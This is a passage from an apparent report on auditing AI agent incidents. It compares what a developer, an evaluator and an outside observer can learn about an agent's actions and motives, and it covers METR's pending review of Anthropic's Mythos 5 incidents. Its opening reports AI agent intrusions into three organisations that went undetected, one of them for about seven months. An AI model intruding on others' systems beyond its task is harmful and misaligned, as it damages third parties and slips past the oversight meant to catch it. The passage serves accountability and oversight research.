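Outside observers can also miss an incident, even when it affects them. The incidents that Anthropic reported in July affected three organisations, and the two it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. But outsiders don't have to wait for a company to search its own records, where the fourth Anthropic incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

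### What each position can establish

Anthropic, AISI and Transluce could answer different parts of an auditor's questions:

| Question | Developer (Anthropic) | Evaluator (AISI) | Outside observer (Transluce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the agent seen? | Nearly everything, from full transcripts | Nearly everything, from its own transcripts | At most, what public services returned |
| What did it take to be true? | Its statements, plus weak evidence from internal activity | Its statements, sometimes only in summary | Only what can be guessed from its requests |
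| What did it do? | Tool calls; effects on others need outside confirmation | Tool calls and network traffic; effects on others need outside confirmation | Effects that left a public trace |
| Why did it act? | Replays from the original run, and a search of the training data | Simulated replications of the exercise | Little beyond the likely task |
| Which model and operator were responsible? | Known | Known | Often unknown |

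The developer has by far the best evidence about causes. Only Anthropic could examine how Mythos 5's training might have contributed, though it found no single root cause. But Anthropic was also reviewing its own products, and it chose which transcripts to search, designed the experiments and judged the results. METR and Redwood Research were more independent in their work at OpenAI, but they couldn't run the main model and so couldn't do the kind of replays that changed Anthropic's mind.

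METR's review of the Anthropic incidents could combine these advantages. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic had said in July that the reviewers would also be able to sample from the relevant models. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. If work began at once, the initial period would have ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can already check its interpretation of that run, but not the replay rates.
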